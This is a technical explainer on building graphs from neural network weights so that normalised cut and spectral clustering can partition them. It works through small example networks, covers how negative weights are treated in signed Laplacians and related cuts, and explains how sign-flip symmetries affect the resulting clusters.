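# Turning neural network weights into graphs that normalised cut can partition

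## What normalised cut assumes and what a weight matrix supplies

Normalised cut measures how cleanly a graph divides into clusters. A weighted graph is a set of nodes joined in pairs by edges, each with a number for its strength. The normalised cut of a division is low when most of the edge strength lies inside the clusters rather than between them. *Normalized Cuts and Image Segmentation* (Shi and Malik, 2000) introduced the measure to split pictures into regions. The nodes were pixels, and two pixels shared a strong edge if they were close together and had similar brightness.

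*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) applies the same measure to artificial neural networks to find out whether a trained network divides into groups of neurons that an engineer could inspect one group at a time. It uses only the network's weights, without running the network on any data. The mathematics of normalised cut holds only for edges that are symmetric and never negative, and its results make sense only if all edges are on one scale. A network's weights meet none of these conditions, so anyone who wants to cut a network has to convert it first, and the choice of conversion affects which clusters come out.

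### From a network to a graph

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. The first layer holds the input (say, the brightness of each pixel in an image) and the last holds the output (say, a score for each digit from 0 to 9). The layers in between are called hidden layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer multiplies the value of every neuron in the previous layer by the weight of the connection between them. It adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a simple function to the total. This function is often ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of examples.

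In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), every neuron in a layer feeds every neuron in the next. The weights between two neighbouring layers form a weight matrix, with a row for each sending neuron and a column for each receiving one.

The running example is a small MLP with two inputs (x₁ and x₂), two hidden neurons (h₁ and h₂) and two outputs (y₁ and y₂). The weight between neurons with the same index is 3 and every other weight is 1, so both weight matrices have 3 on the diagonal and 1 off it. The network looks like two weakly linked strands, one for each index.

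A weight graph has the network's neurons as its nodes and takes its edges from the weights. Its adjacency matrix is the table of edge strengths between every pair of nodes:

| | x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y₁ | y₂ | degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| h₁ | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| h₂ | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| y₁ | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
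| y₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Each weight appears twice, once on each side of the diagonal, because an undirected edge from x₁ to h₁ is also an edge from h₁ to x₁. The weight matrices are blocks of this larger table, and every other entry is zero because weights connect only neurons in adjacent layers.

### The measure

The last column gives each node's degree, the sum of its edge strengths. The volume of a cluster is the sum of its nodes' degrees. Write $W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ for the total strength of the edges that run from cluster $X_i$ to the rest of the graph. The normalised cut, or n-cut, of a division into $k$ clusters is then

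$$\text{n-cut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}.$$

In the running example, the natural division puts x₁, h₁ and y₁ in one cluster and x₂, h₂ and y₂ in the other. Each cluster is a cross-layer module, meaning that it holds some of the neurons of several consecutive layers. Four edges of strength 1 run between the two modules, and each module has volume 4 + 8 + 4 = 16, so the n-cut is 4/16 + 4/16 = 0.5.

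Dividing by volume counters a bias that Shi and Malik observed in an older approach. That approach minimised only the total strength of the severed edges, which favours cutting off small sets of isolated nodes. In the running example, separating x₁ from everything else severs edges of total strength 4, the same as separating the two modules, so the older approach scores both divisions equally. Dividing by volume gives them different scores, with an n-cut of 4/4 + 4/28, or about 1.14, for separating x₁ alone.

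Low n-cut also means high cohesion, with no trade-off between the two. *GANC* (Tabatabaei, Coates and Rabbat, 2011), a paper on a faster clustering algorithm, expresses the n-cut as $k$ minus the normalised association, which is the sum of the shares of volume that stay inside each cluster. Each module in the example keeps 12 of its 16 units of volume, so the n-cut is again 2 − (0.75 + 0.75) = 0.5.

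Published values are not always comparable, because some authors put a factor of one half in front of the sum. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007), the standard introduction, defines the measure this way, which would turn 0.5 into 0.25. Its later identities, including the ones below, hold for the version without the half. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), the forerunner of the work by Filan and colleagues, has a footnote stating that its values differ from the usual definition by a factor of 2. All values here omit the half.

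### Spectral clustering

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is NP-hard, which means computer scientists expect no method to solve every large case in reasonable time. Shi and Malik include Papadimitriou's proof that the problem remains NP-hard even for graphs laid out as a grid. A graph with $n$ nodes has $2^{n-1}-1$ two-way divisions, so the six neurons of the running example have 31, few enough to check them all.

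Spectral clustering is the usual way round this. It rests on the graph Laplacian, $L = D - A$, where $A$ is the adjacency matrix and $D$ is the table with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Give every node $i$ a number $f_i$. Then

$$f^\top L f=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,(f_i-f_j)^2 .$$

Each edge adds to $f^\top Lf$ its strength times the squared difference between the numbers $f$ assigns to its two ends. If all nodes in a cluster have the same number, only edges between clusters add to the total. For two clusters, von Luxburg gives the nodes of $X_1$ the number $\sqrt{\mathrm{vol}(X_2)/\mathrm{vol}(X_1)}$ and those of $X_2$ the number $-\sqrt{\mathrm{vol}(X_1)/\mathrm{vol}(X_2)}$. Then the ratio $f^\top Lf / f^\top Df$ equals the n-cut exactly, and the numbers, weighted by degree, sum to zero.

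The restated problem becomes tractable if we relax it by letting the nodes take any real values instead of just two, while still requiring the degree-weighted numbers to sum to zero. The best $f$ is then a solution of $Lu=\lambda Du$, an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, and standard software computes these quickly. The lowest eigenvalue is always 0, and its eigenvector gives every node the same number, so it doesn't separate them. The eigenvector with the second-lowest eigenvalue solves the relaxed problem.

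In the running example, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 1.5 and 2. The eigenvector for 0.5 has the value 1 at x₁, h₁ and y₁ and −1 at the other three neurons, so it separates the two modules exactly. The n-cut of this division is also 0.5. No two-way division of this network has a lower n-cut, because the relaxed minimum cannot exceed the true one.

In real networks, however, the eigenvectors usually take a spread of values. The full procedure for $k$ clusters, which Filan and colleagues adapt from von Luxburg, is as follows.

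1. Compute the degrees, the Laplacian $L$ and its normalised form $D^{-1}L$.
2. Compute the $k$ eigenvectors of $D^{-1}L$ with the lowest eigenvalues. (These are the same vectors that solve $Lu=\lambda Du$.)
3. Give each node $k$ coordinates, namely its entries in those $k$ eigenvectors.
4. Group the resulting points with k-means, an algorithm that places $k$ centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.
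5. Compute the n-cut of the clusters that come out.

The method approximates twice, first in the relaxation and then in k-means, whose result depends on where the centres start. Von Luxburg warns that the relaxed solution comes with no guarantee of quality. Her example, from Guattery and Miller, is a ladder-shaped graph with some rungs missing. An ideal cut splits it across the middle and severs two edges. The unnormalised variant of spectral clustering splits it lengthwise and severs every remaining rung, and the result gets worse in proportion to the size of the graph. She thinks the method is popular because it is an easy linear algebra problem, not because its solutions are particularly good.

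Filan and colleagues define a neural network's n-cut as the value for whatever clustering the procedure returns, which is an upper bound on the lowest possible value. A network with a high measured n-cut may therefore still have a good division that the algorithm missed.

### Where symmetry and non-negativity enter

*Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) states that spectral clustering needs an undirected graph with non-negative edge weights. These two conditions serve different purposes, and *Notes on Elementary Spectral Graph Theory* (Gallier, 2013) treats them separately.

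Normalised cut first assumes that the adjacency matrix is symmetric. A symmetric matrix of real numbers always has real eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another, so one can pick out the eigenvectors with the lowest eigenvalues. A matrix without symmetry can have complex eigenvalues, which have no order from low to high. If the adjacency matrix of a feed-forward network leaves out the mirrored half and lists the neurons layer by layer, all its non-zero entries lie above the diagonal, and the eigenvalues of $D - A$ are just the neurons' outgoing totals. Any rearrangement of the weights that kept those totals would give the same eigenvalues, so they carry no information about groups.

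The formula for $f^\top Lf$ also needs symmetry, but Gallier's proof of it goes through for edges of either sign. Non-negativity enters one step later. If no $A_{ij}$ is negative, every term in the sum is zero or more, so $f^\top Lf$ can never fall below zero. That property is positive semi-definiteness, and it is why the eigenvalues start at 0. A negative edge breaks it, since its term goes further down the further apart the two ends are. Two nodes joined by a single edge of strength −1 already give a Laplacian with eigenvalues −2 and 0, and the constant vector is no longer the lowest. (Signed Laplacians repair this by changing how degrees are computed.)

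Negative weights can also make a node's degree zero or negative. The n-cut divides by volumes, and the normalised Laplacian divides by each node's degree, so every degree has to be positive. A neuron with weights 2 and −2 would have degree zero, and one with weights 1 and −3 would have degree −2. A node with no edges also has degree zero, so Gallier rules out isolated nodes, and Filan and colleagues drop any neuron that has lost all its weights.

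N-cut can also be interpreted in terms of a random walk, which von Luxburg credits to Meilă and Shi's *A Random Walks View of Spectral Segmentation* (2001). A walker at node $i$ steps to node $j$ with probability $A_{ij}/d_i$, where $d_i$ is the degree of $i$. These are probabilities only if no edge is negative. If the walker's chance of being at each node starts proportional to the node's degree, it stays that way after every step because $A$ is symmetric. Under that distribution, $W(X_i,\bar X_i)/\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the chance that a walker in cluster $X_i$ leaves it on the next step, and n-cut is the sum of these chances over all clusters.

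Von Luxburg proves the random-walk reading for connected graphs that are not bipartite, but the weight graph of an MLP is bipartite. Each step takes the walker from an odd-numbered layer to an even-numbered one or back, so a walker who starts at one node never settles into the long-run distribution. The reading still holds because it needs only a single step from the right starting distribution. *Kemeny's constant via matrix compression and eigenvalue interlacing* (Abiad, Carmona and colleagues, 2026) gives it for any connected weighted graph.

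### How to read a value

Filan and colleagues give a version of the same idea without a walk. They cut every edge in the middle, so that each of its two nodes keeps a half-edge with the full strength of the original. They then pick one of the $k$ clusters uniformly at random, and pick one of the half-edges attached to its nodes with probability proportional to strength. The probability that this half-edge leads out of the cluster is the n-cut divided by $k$. In the running example, each module has half-edges with a total strength of 16, of which 4 leads out, so the probability is 0.5/2, or one in four.

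This procedure is equally likely to select any cluster, so a cluster of three neurons counts as much towards the n-cut as one of three hundred. A handful of nearly detached neurons can therefore lower the n-cut noticeably.

The n-cut lies between 0 and $k$. Abiad and colleagues note that each cluster contributes at most 1, and it contributes exactly 1 when it has no internal edges, as with any cluster inside a single layer of an MLP. A more useful reference point is $k-1$, the n-cut of a network with no structure. Suppose every neuron has equally strong edges to all neurons in the neighbouring layers, and each of $k$ clusters takes the same share of every layer. An edge from a neuron then leads to the neuron's own cluster with probability $1/k$ and to another cluster with probability $(k-1)/k$. Each cluster therefore contributes $(k-1)/k$, and the $k$ contributions sum to $k-1$. If all weights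 in the running example were 2, the two modules would have an n-cut of 8/16 + 8/16 = 1.

For 12 clusters, the number that Filan and colleagues use, the landmark is 11. They measured n-cuts between 10.2 and 10.4 in untrained MLPs with random weights, so about 85 to 87 per cent of half-edge strength leaves its cluster, compared with 92 per cent at the landmark. Some of this shortfall is expected, because random weights are uneven and the algorithm can exploit the unevenness. The clusters also need not take equal shares of every layer, and the arithmetic is different for clusters made of whole layers. An n-cut of 10 in a trained network is only slightly below the range for untrained networks.

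N-cut values for different $k$ are not comparable. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* used four clusters, for which the landmark is 3, and found n-cuts between 2.3 and 2.45 for untrained MLPs. The overall size of the weights does not affect n-cut, because doubling every weight doubles every cut and every volume. A change in n-cut during training therefore cannot come from uniform growth in the weights.

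### The standard recipe and the shuffled copies

Most later work starts from the conversion that Filan and colleagues used for MLPs. Every neuron with at least one non-zero weight becomes a node, including the input pixels and the outputs. Neurons in adjacent layers share an undirected edge whose strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. The conversion ignores biases because each belongs to a single neuron, not a pair. Filan and colleagues then divide this absolute-weight graph using spectral clustering with $k = 12$.

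Their main MLPs had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and classified images of 28 by 28 pixels into ten classes, so the graph has up to 1,818 nodes. The choice of 12 clusters is somewhat arbitrary. Repeating some experiments with 4, 7 and 10 clusters gave similar results, but with two clusters the effect they were looking for disappeared.

A low n-cut can come from the spread of the weights alone. If a few weights are large and most are close to zero, some division will avoid cutting the large ones even when they are scattered at random. To control for this, each network is compared with shuffled copies, in which the entries of each weight matrix are randomly permuted so that every layer keeps the same weights in a different arrangement. For convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, the graph's nodes are groups of neurons called channels, and the edge strengths are shuffled after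 the graph is built. The clustering is run on 50 copies of each network (100 for large networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection) to count how many score as low as the original. If none of the 50 does, the p-value is about 0.02, the smallest that 50 copies allow.

The running example is small enough to check every case. Each of its weight matrices holds two 3s and two 1s, which can be arranged in six ways, so there are 36 possible copies. Their best two-way n-cuts average about 0.72, and the lowest value is 0.5, which six copies reach. Four of those six only relabel the original modules. In the other two, one hidden neuron has strong weights to both inputs and the other has strong weights to both outputs, so the clusters are different but the score is the same. By this test the example's two obvious modules are unremarkable, because a network of only six neurons can easily match their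 score by chance.

With hundreds of neurons per layer, the test becomes very sensitive. Five MLPs trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, without pruning or special penalties had an average n-cut of 10.024. Their shuffled copies averaged 10.165, with a standard deviation of 0.035, and all five networks scored below all 50 of their copies. The difference is statistically clear but small. In the trained networks, 83.5 per cent of half-edges leave the cluster, compared with 84.7 per cent in the shuffled copies, so the trained networks are far from splitting into separate pieces.

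The comparison with shuffled copies and the comparison with untrained networks can also disagree. Filan and colleagues trained other MLPs on the same digits with L₁ regularisation, a penalty on the sum of absolute weights that drives many weights towards zero. Those networks had an average n-cut of 9.06, well below that of any untrained MLP, but their shuffled copies averaged 6.50. By this measure, the trained arrangement was much less clusterable than a random arrangement of the same weights. Filan and colleagues call the n-cut itself absolute clusterability and its position among the copies' n-cuts relative clusterability.

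Besides destroying groups, shuffling also evens out the degrees within a layer. If training has given a few neurons much larger weights than their neighbours, the shuffled copies lose that inequality. A gap between a network and its copies is therefore evidence of some non-random arrangement, which may or may not be modular.

### Where weights and affinities part ways

In the graphs Shi and Malik built from images, each edge's strength was an affinity, a non-negative number that can be read as a reason to keep two nodes together. They chose it to reflect how likely two pixels were to belong to the same object. A neural network weight is a multiplier in a sum, and it differs from an affinity in several ways.

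- Weights have signs. The absolute value removes them, and as Hod and colleagues acknowledge, their analysis then cannot distinguish positive from negative associations. A weight that suppresses a neuron ties it to its source just as firmly as one that excites it.
- Weights run one way, from each layer to the next. Mirroring the table hides the direction but leaves the layers in place, so two neurons in the same layer never share an edge, however alike they are. Two similar pixels side by side always would.
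- Nothing in the definition of n-cut settles how a weight's size should become a strength. The absolute value is one option and the square is another. In a convolutional network there is a whole grid of weights between two channels, and someone has to boil it down to one number.
- Weights have no common scale. Doubling all of them leaves the n-cut alone, but doubling those of a single layer does not. Filan and colleagues also point out that in a ReLU network one can multiply a hidden neuron's inputs by a positive number and divide its outputs by the same number without changing what the network computes. The graph changes all the same.
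- Weight matrices are usually full. Shi and Malik gave pixels beyond a certain distance no edge at all, whereas a trained MLP has some weight, often tiny, between nearly every pair of neurons in adjacent layers. Pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, thins the graph but also alters the network.
- Many modern networks have residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. These paths have no entry in any weight matrix. Hod and colleagues deal with a unit that feeds several layers by counting those inputs as separate neurons, so one unit of the network can end up as several nodes in different clusters.

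## Negative weights: absolute values, positive parts and signed cuts

Normalised cut requires non-negative edge weights, but a trained network usually has weights of both signs, so whoever builds the graph has to decide what a negative weight implies about the two neurons it joins. A weight of −5 is a strong link if edges represent dependence, because the receiving neuron responds strongly to the sending one. If edges represent similarity, the same weight is a reason to put the two neurons in different clusters.

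A second small network shows how much depends on this choice. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two ReLU hidden units without biases:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-2x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(-2x_1+2x_2).$$

### The case for each reading

The argument for dependence runs as follows.

1. The purpose of clustering a network is to find groups of neurons that someone can study one group at a time.
2. This works only if events outside a group have little effect inside it.
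3. When a sending neuron's value rises by one, the receiver's total changes by the weight between them. The sign sets the direction of the change, and the absolute value sets its size.
4. Severing a weight of −2 therefore removes as much influence as severing a weight of 2, so the strength of an edge should depend only on the size of the weight.

Filan and colleagues give the first premise as the aim of their work, and their absolute-weight graph follows from it. Squaring the weights would also discard the signs. The third premise is the weak point because it is about one weight at a time, and two weights can each have a large influence that cancels the other's later in the network.

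The argument for similarity starts from a different purpose.

1. Clustering should find neurons that respond to the same things.
2. A positive weight raises the receiver's total when the sender is active, so the two tend to be active together. A negative weight tends to keep them apart.
3. A positive weight is therefore evidence that two neurons belong together, and a negative weight is evidence that they don't, which is more than a missing edge would show.
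4. A good division should keep positive weights inside clusters and leave negative ones between them.

For social networks of friends and enemies, *Applications of Structural Balance in Signed Social Networks* (Kunegis, 2014) takes a negative edge to mean that two people belong on opposite sides, and builds on the rule that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. Neural networks have a similar rule. Along a single path through linear units, the first neuron's effect on the last is the product of the weights, so two negative weights in a row produce a positive effect. With ReLU units, this holds only while the middle unit is active, because an inactive unit outputs zero.

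The second premise is the doubtful one here. A neuron adds up many inputs, so one positive weight doesn't guarantee that it is active when the sender is. Correlations would measure joint activity directly. The two purposes also differ, because a neuron can depend heavily on another that it never resembles.

### Three simple conversions

If the weights keep their signs, every neuron in the example has degree 2 − 2 = 0, so both the n-cut and the normalised Laplacian are undefined.

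Taking absolute values gives a ring of four edges, x₁–h₁–x₂–h₂–x₁, each of strength 2, so every neuron has degree 4. There are two ways to pair each input with one hidden unit. Both cut two edges with a total strength of 4 and give each cluster a volume of 8, so both have an n-cut of 4/8 + 4/8 = 1.0. No other two-way division scores lower. The eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian are 0, 1, 1 and 2. Because the second-lowest value occurs twice, its eigenvector is not unique, and the pairing that spectral clustering returns depends on the details of the software.

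Keeping only the positive weights leaves two edges, x₁–h₁ and x₂–h₂, with no edge connecting one pair to the other. Dividing the graph into these two pairs gives an n-cut of 0, the best possible score.

The perfect score is misleading. Together, the two hidden units compute twice the absolute difference of the inputs, h₁ + h₂ = 2|x₁ − x₂|, and each unit depends on both inputs. If x₁ is 5, then h₁ is 10 when x₂ is 0, 4 when x₂ is 3, and 0 when x₂ is 5 or more. An engineer who studied x₁ and h₁ as a separate module would miss what h₁ does. The positive-part graph describes a network without the negative weights. For non-negative inputs, that network's hidden units add up to 2x₁ + 2x₂, which is 12 when both inputs are 3, whereas the real network's hidden units add up to 0.

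The tie at 1.0 is the right answer for studying groups separately, because this network has no two halves that work independently. It equals the landmark of *k* − 1 for a network with no structure. But the tie hides that h₁ rises with x₁ and falls with x₂. Tomasso, Rusnak and Tešić (2022) observe in their survey of clustering with signed edges, *Advances in Scaling Community Discovery Methods for Large Signed Graph Networks*, that dropping the negative edges and treating them as positive both lose a lot of information.

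### The signed Laplacian and signed cuts

The signed Laplacian keeps the signs and repairs the degrees. Let $W$ be the symmetric table of signed weights, and let $\bar D$ hold the absolute degrees $\bar d_i=\sum_j|w_{ij}|$ on its diagonal. Then

$$\bar L=\bar D-W,\qquad f^\top\bar Lf=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}|w_{ij}|\,\bigl(f_i-\mathrm{sgn}(w_{ij})f_j\bigr)^2 .$$

A positive edge contributes the same as in the ordinary Laplacian. A negative edge contributes its strength times the square of the sum of the numbers at its ends, which is zero when one number is the negative of the other. No term can be negative, so no eigenvalue is negative. Every neuron with an edge has a positive absolute degree, so the normalised version exists too.

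In the example, the normalised signed Laplacian has the eigenvalues 0, 1, 1 and 2, the same as for the absolute-weight graph, but the eigenvector for 0 is no longer constant. It is 1 at x₁ and h₁ and −1 at x₂ and h₂, so the signs break the tie.

The two sets of eigenvalues agree because the example is balanced, meaning its nodes can be divided into two sides with only positive edges within each side and only negative edges between them. A connected graph is balanced exactly when every cycle has an even number of negative edges. Following earlier work by Kunegis, Gallier (2016) proves in *Spectral Theory of Unsigned and Signed Graphs Applications to Graph Clustering* that a balanced graph has the same Laplacian eigenvalues with or without its signs, and that the eigenvectors differ only in the signs of their entries. Changing the sign of one weight in the example leaves the ring with an odd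 number of negative edges. The lowest eigenvalue then rises to about 0.29, and no division satisfies every edge. In a full weight matrix, any two senders and any two receivers form a ring of four edges, so a trained layer is very unlikely to be balanced. The large social networks that Kunegis measured weren't balanced either.

The signed Laplacian approximates a signed version of the cut. For two clusters, Kunegis defines the signed ratio cut as

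$$\Bigl(\tfrac1{|V_1|}+\tfrac1{|V_2|}\Bigr)\Bigl(\mathrm{Cut}^+(V_1,V_2)+\tfrac12\mathrm{Cut}^-(V_1,V_1)+\tfrac12\mathrm{Cut}^-(V_2,V_2)\Bigr).$$

The signed cut adds up the positive edges between clusters and the negative edges inside them. The formula halves the internal terms because the sum counts each internal edge twice, once from each end. A ratio cut divides by the number of nodes, whereas n-cut divides by volume. Grouping x₁ with h₁ and x₂ with h₂ respects the signs and scores 0, while the opposite pairing scores 8.

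Gallier extends the idea to normalised cut with any number of clusters:

$$\text{sNcut}(X_1,\dots,X_k)=\sum_{i=1}^k\frac{\mathrm{cut}(X_i,\bar X_i)+2\,\mathrm{links}^-(X_i,X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}.$$

The cut and the volume use absolute weights, and links⁻ is the total strength of negative edges inside the cluster, again counted from both ends. Both pairings in the example have a cut of 4 and volumes of 8. The sign-respecting division has no negative edges inside its clusters, so its signed n-cut is 4/8 + 4/8 = 1.0. In the opposite pairing, each cluster contains one edge of −2, so links⁻ is 4 for each cluster and the signed n-cut is 12/8 + 12/8 = 3.0.

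The score of 1.0 shows a weakness in the signed n-cut, because it comes entirely from the two negative edges between the clusters, where negative edges should be if weights represent similarity. Gallier acknowledges this and contrasts his measure with correlation clustering, a related problem that counts only positive edges between clusters and negative edges inside them, without fixing the number of clusters or dividing by volume. When volumes are equal, a negative edge inside a cluster adds twice as much to the signed n-cut as the same edge between clusters. Minimising the signed n-cut therefore still tends to place negative edges between clusters, but the score would be even lower if the graph had no negative edges.

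### Knyazev's case for the ordinary Laplacian

*On spectral partitioning of signed graphs* (Knyazev, 2017) argues that the repair is unnecessary and that the ordinary Laplacian, $D-W$ with signed degrees, divides signed graphs better. The argument rests on a mechanical model in which each node is a mass that can move only up or down, and each edge is a spring whose stiffness is the edge's weight. The eigenvectors of the Laplacian are the shapes in which this system vibrates. Springs with positive stiffness make the masses they connect move together at low frequencies. A spring under tension that pushes its ends apart has negative stiffness and makes the masses move in opposite directions. Negative eigenvalues are not a problem in this model. To partition the graph, Knyazev takes the non-constant eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue and puts nodes with positive and negative entries in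 separate clusters.

Knyazev supports this with small examples. In a chain of masses with one negative (repulsive) link, he proves that the lowest eigenvector of the signed Laplacian is the same as if the link were missing. The ordinary Laplacian's eigenvector jumps sharply at the link. He estimates that, with a link weight of −0.05, the signed Laplacian's eigenvector is about 12 times as sensitive to noise as the ordinary Laplacian's.

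His dumbbell graph is a more striking case. It has two fully connected groups, of six and seven nodes, joined by two edges of weight 1 and two of weight −1. The ordinary Laplacian separates the groups, but the lowest eigenvector of the signed Laplacian appears to split the smaller group, putting two of its nodes with the larger one.

The dumbbell example shows a problem with sorting eigenvector entries by sign more than with the signed cut itself. Separating the two groups cuts two positive edges, and any other division cuts at least five, so this separation is also the exact optimum of the signed ratio cut. In the signed Laplacian's lowest eigenvector, the larger group's entries are more than six times as large as any in the smaller group, which has both positive and negative entries. Sorting by sign therefore splits the smaller group, while k-means would keep it together because it sorts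 by distance.

Knyazev also objects that the signed ratio cut counts positive edges between clusters twice as heavily as negative ones. That would be true only if the sum counted each negative edge inside a cluster once. Kunegis's definition counts it twice, so both kinds of edge count equally. If $N$ is the total strength of all negative edges, the signed ratio cut equals the ordinary ratio cut plus $N(1/|V_1|+1/|V_2|)$, a term that favours clusters of equal size.

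Signed degrees limit the ordinary Laplacian's use for normalised cut, and Knyazev mostly avoids the normalised version. In the four-neuron example, the unnormalised ordinary Laplacian has a lowest eigenvalue of −4, and its eigenvector gives the same division as the signed Laplacian. Both methods treat negative weights as dissimilarity, so neither would show an engineer that h₁ depends on x₂.

### Later remedies

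The signed ratio cut has a further problem with more than two clusters, which Tomasso and colleagues explain with an argument from Chiang and colleagues. Two nodes outside cluster 1 must be together in cluster 2 if there are only two clusters, but they may be in different clusters if there are three or more. Chiang and colleagues proposed the balance normalised cut, which adds the positive edges leaving a cluster to the negative edges inside it and divides by the absolute volume, so negative edges between clusters do not add to the total.

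*SPONGE* (2019) introduced a method that goes further and rewards negative edges between clusters. Its score is

$$\sum_{i=1}^k\frac{\mathrm{cut}^+(X_i,\bar X_i)+\tau^-\,\mathrm{vol}^-(X_i)}{\mathrm{cut}^-(X_i,\bar X_i)+\tau^+\,\mathrm{vol}^+(X_i)},$$

where the plus and minus signs mark sums over positive and negative edges, and the two constants τ⁺ and τ⁻ keep the fraction from being dominated by tiny clusters or small denominators. Negative edges that leave the cluster now make the denominator larger and the score lower. As with n-cut, relaxing the problem turns it into an eigenvector calculation, this time with two matrices.

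The measures give the two pairings in the example the following scores.

| Measure (lower is better) | x₁ with h₁, x₂ with h₂ | x₁ with h₂, x₂ with h₁ |
|---|---|---|
| n-cut, absolute weights | 1 | 1 |
| n-cut, positive weights only | 0 | 2 |
| signed ratio cut | 0 | 8 |
| signed n-cut | 1 | 3 |
| balance normalised cut | 0 | 2 |
| SPONGE, both constants set to 1 | 1 | 4 |

The scales differ, so only comparisons along a row mean anything.

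Another remedy combines positive and negative edges differently. The signed Laplacian is the sum of two matrices, the ordinary Laplacian of the positive edges and a matrix $Q^-=D^-+W^-$ built from the sizes of the negative ones. *Clustering Signed Networks with the Geometric Mean of Laplacians* (Mercado, Tudisco and Hein, 2017) shows that adding the two can hide clusters, and replaces the sum with a geometric mean of matrices. Suppose one vector marks the true clusters and has eigenvalue 0.01 in the positive matrix and 1 in the negative one, because only the positive edges show the clusters. An uninformative vector has eigenvalue 0.4 in both. The sums are 1.01 and 0.8, so the uninformative vector has the smaller value and comes first, whereas the geometric means are 0.1 and 0.4, which puts the true clusters first. The geometric mean takes more computation than the sum.

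Mercado and colleagues also analyse random graphs with planted clusters of equal size. On average over such graphs, the usual normalised signed Laplacians find the clusters only if the positive edges outweigh the negative ones in total, a condition that does not depend on the clusters. A weight graph with more negative than positive weight would violate it. But the result may not carry over exactly, because their model allows both a positive and a negative edge between the same two nodes, while two neurons share a single weight. Cucuringu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Spectral Methods for Clustering Signed Networks*, analyse a model with at most one edge per pair. They prove that both SPONGE and the normalised signed Laplacian can recover any number of clusters of unequal size if the graph is dense enough and the signs are not too noisy. Their guarantees assume that positive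 edges mostly join members of the same cluster, which may not be true of a trained network's weights.

### Flipping the sign of a tanh unit

Some networks replace ReLU with tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1 and satisfies tanh(−*z*) = −tanh(*z*). In such a network, reversing the signs of a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias reverses the sign of its value. Reversing the signs of its outgoing weights as well leaves the function the network computes unchanged.

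Sign-based clusters can still change. Suppose h₁ and h₂ in the example were tanh units, and flip h₂. Its incoming weights become 2 and −2, the same as those of h₁, while the absolute-weight graph stays the same. Both hidden units now have a positive edge to x₁ and a negative one to x₂, so x₂ drops out of the graph of positive weights between these four neurons. The best signed n-cut division now has x₁, h₁ and h₂ in one cluster and x₂ alone in the other, with a value of 4/12 + 4/4, or about 1.33. Before the flip, the best division had two neurons on each side.

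Flipping a unit multiplies its row and column of the signed Laplacian by −1. The eigenvalues stay the same, and each eigenvector changes only in the sign of that unit's entry. If the sign of an entry decides the cluster, flipping can put any hidden unit on either side without changing what the network computes. A network with *n* hidden tanh units has $2^n$ such versions, so clusters that depend on signs are not well defined unless someone first fixes a convention for choosing among them.

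*Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives the rule for any odd activation function, such as tanh or sine, whose value at −*z* is the negative of its value at *z*. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, credits the tanh case to Chen and colleagues in 1993. Logistic units, whose values run from 0 to 1, are not odd, but flipping the sign of the input changes the value from *h* to 1 − *h*, and changing the next layer's biases absorbs the constant. Sign-based clusters therefore have the same defect in networks of logistic units.

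ReLU units lack this symmetry. Flipping the incoming weights of h₁ turns it into ReLU(2x₂ − 2x₁), which is active for exactly the inputs where h₁ was inactive, and no change to the outgoing weight can undo that. In general, a single ReLU unit can only be rescaled by a positive factor, which preserves signs. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, prove that whenever no layer is narrower than the input, some settings of the weights have no symmetries besides rescaling and reordering the neurons. Other settings have more symmetries. For example, a ReLU unit that stays active for every input in the range of interest acts as a linear unit, and one can flip its signs by adjusting biases. In their experiments on untrained networks, extra symmetries became more common with depth and rarer with width. The signs of a ReLU network's weights are therefore more meaningful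 than those of a tanh network, though not in every unit.

### Paths that cancel

Absolute values are immune to sign flips, but they can record a strong connection where there is no influence at all. Take a network with inputs x and z, three ReLU units and one output:

$$h_1=h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x),\qquad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(z),\qquad y=3h_1-3h_2+h_3 .$$

The first two units always have the same value, so their contributions to y cancel. The output equals h₃ and depends only on z.

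In the absolute-weight graph, the edges connecting x to y through h₁ and h₂ are the strongest in the network. The division with the lowest n-cut, 1/21 + 1/3 or about 0.38, puts x, h₁, h₂ and y in one cluster and z and h₃ in the other. This groups the output y with x, which has no effect on it, and separates y from z, the only input that does affect it.

The signed n-cut does somewhat better. The cycle through x, h₁, y and h₂ has one negative edge, so no division satisfies all its signs. The division with the lowest signed n-cut, about 0.89, groups y with z, h₃ and h₁, and x with h₂. The output is now in the same cluster as its real input, but two hidden units that always have the same value are in different clusters.

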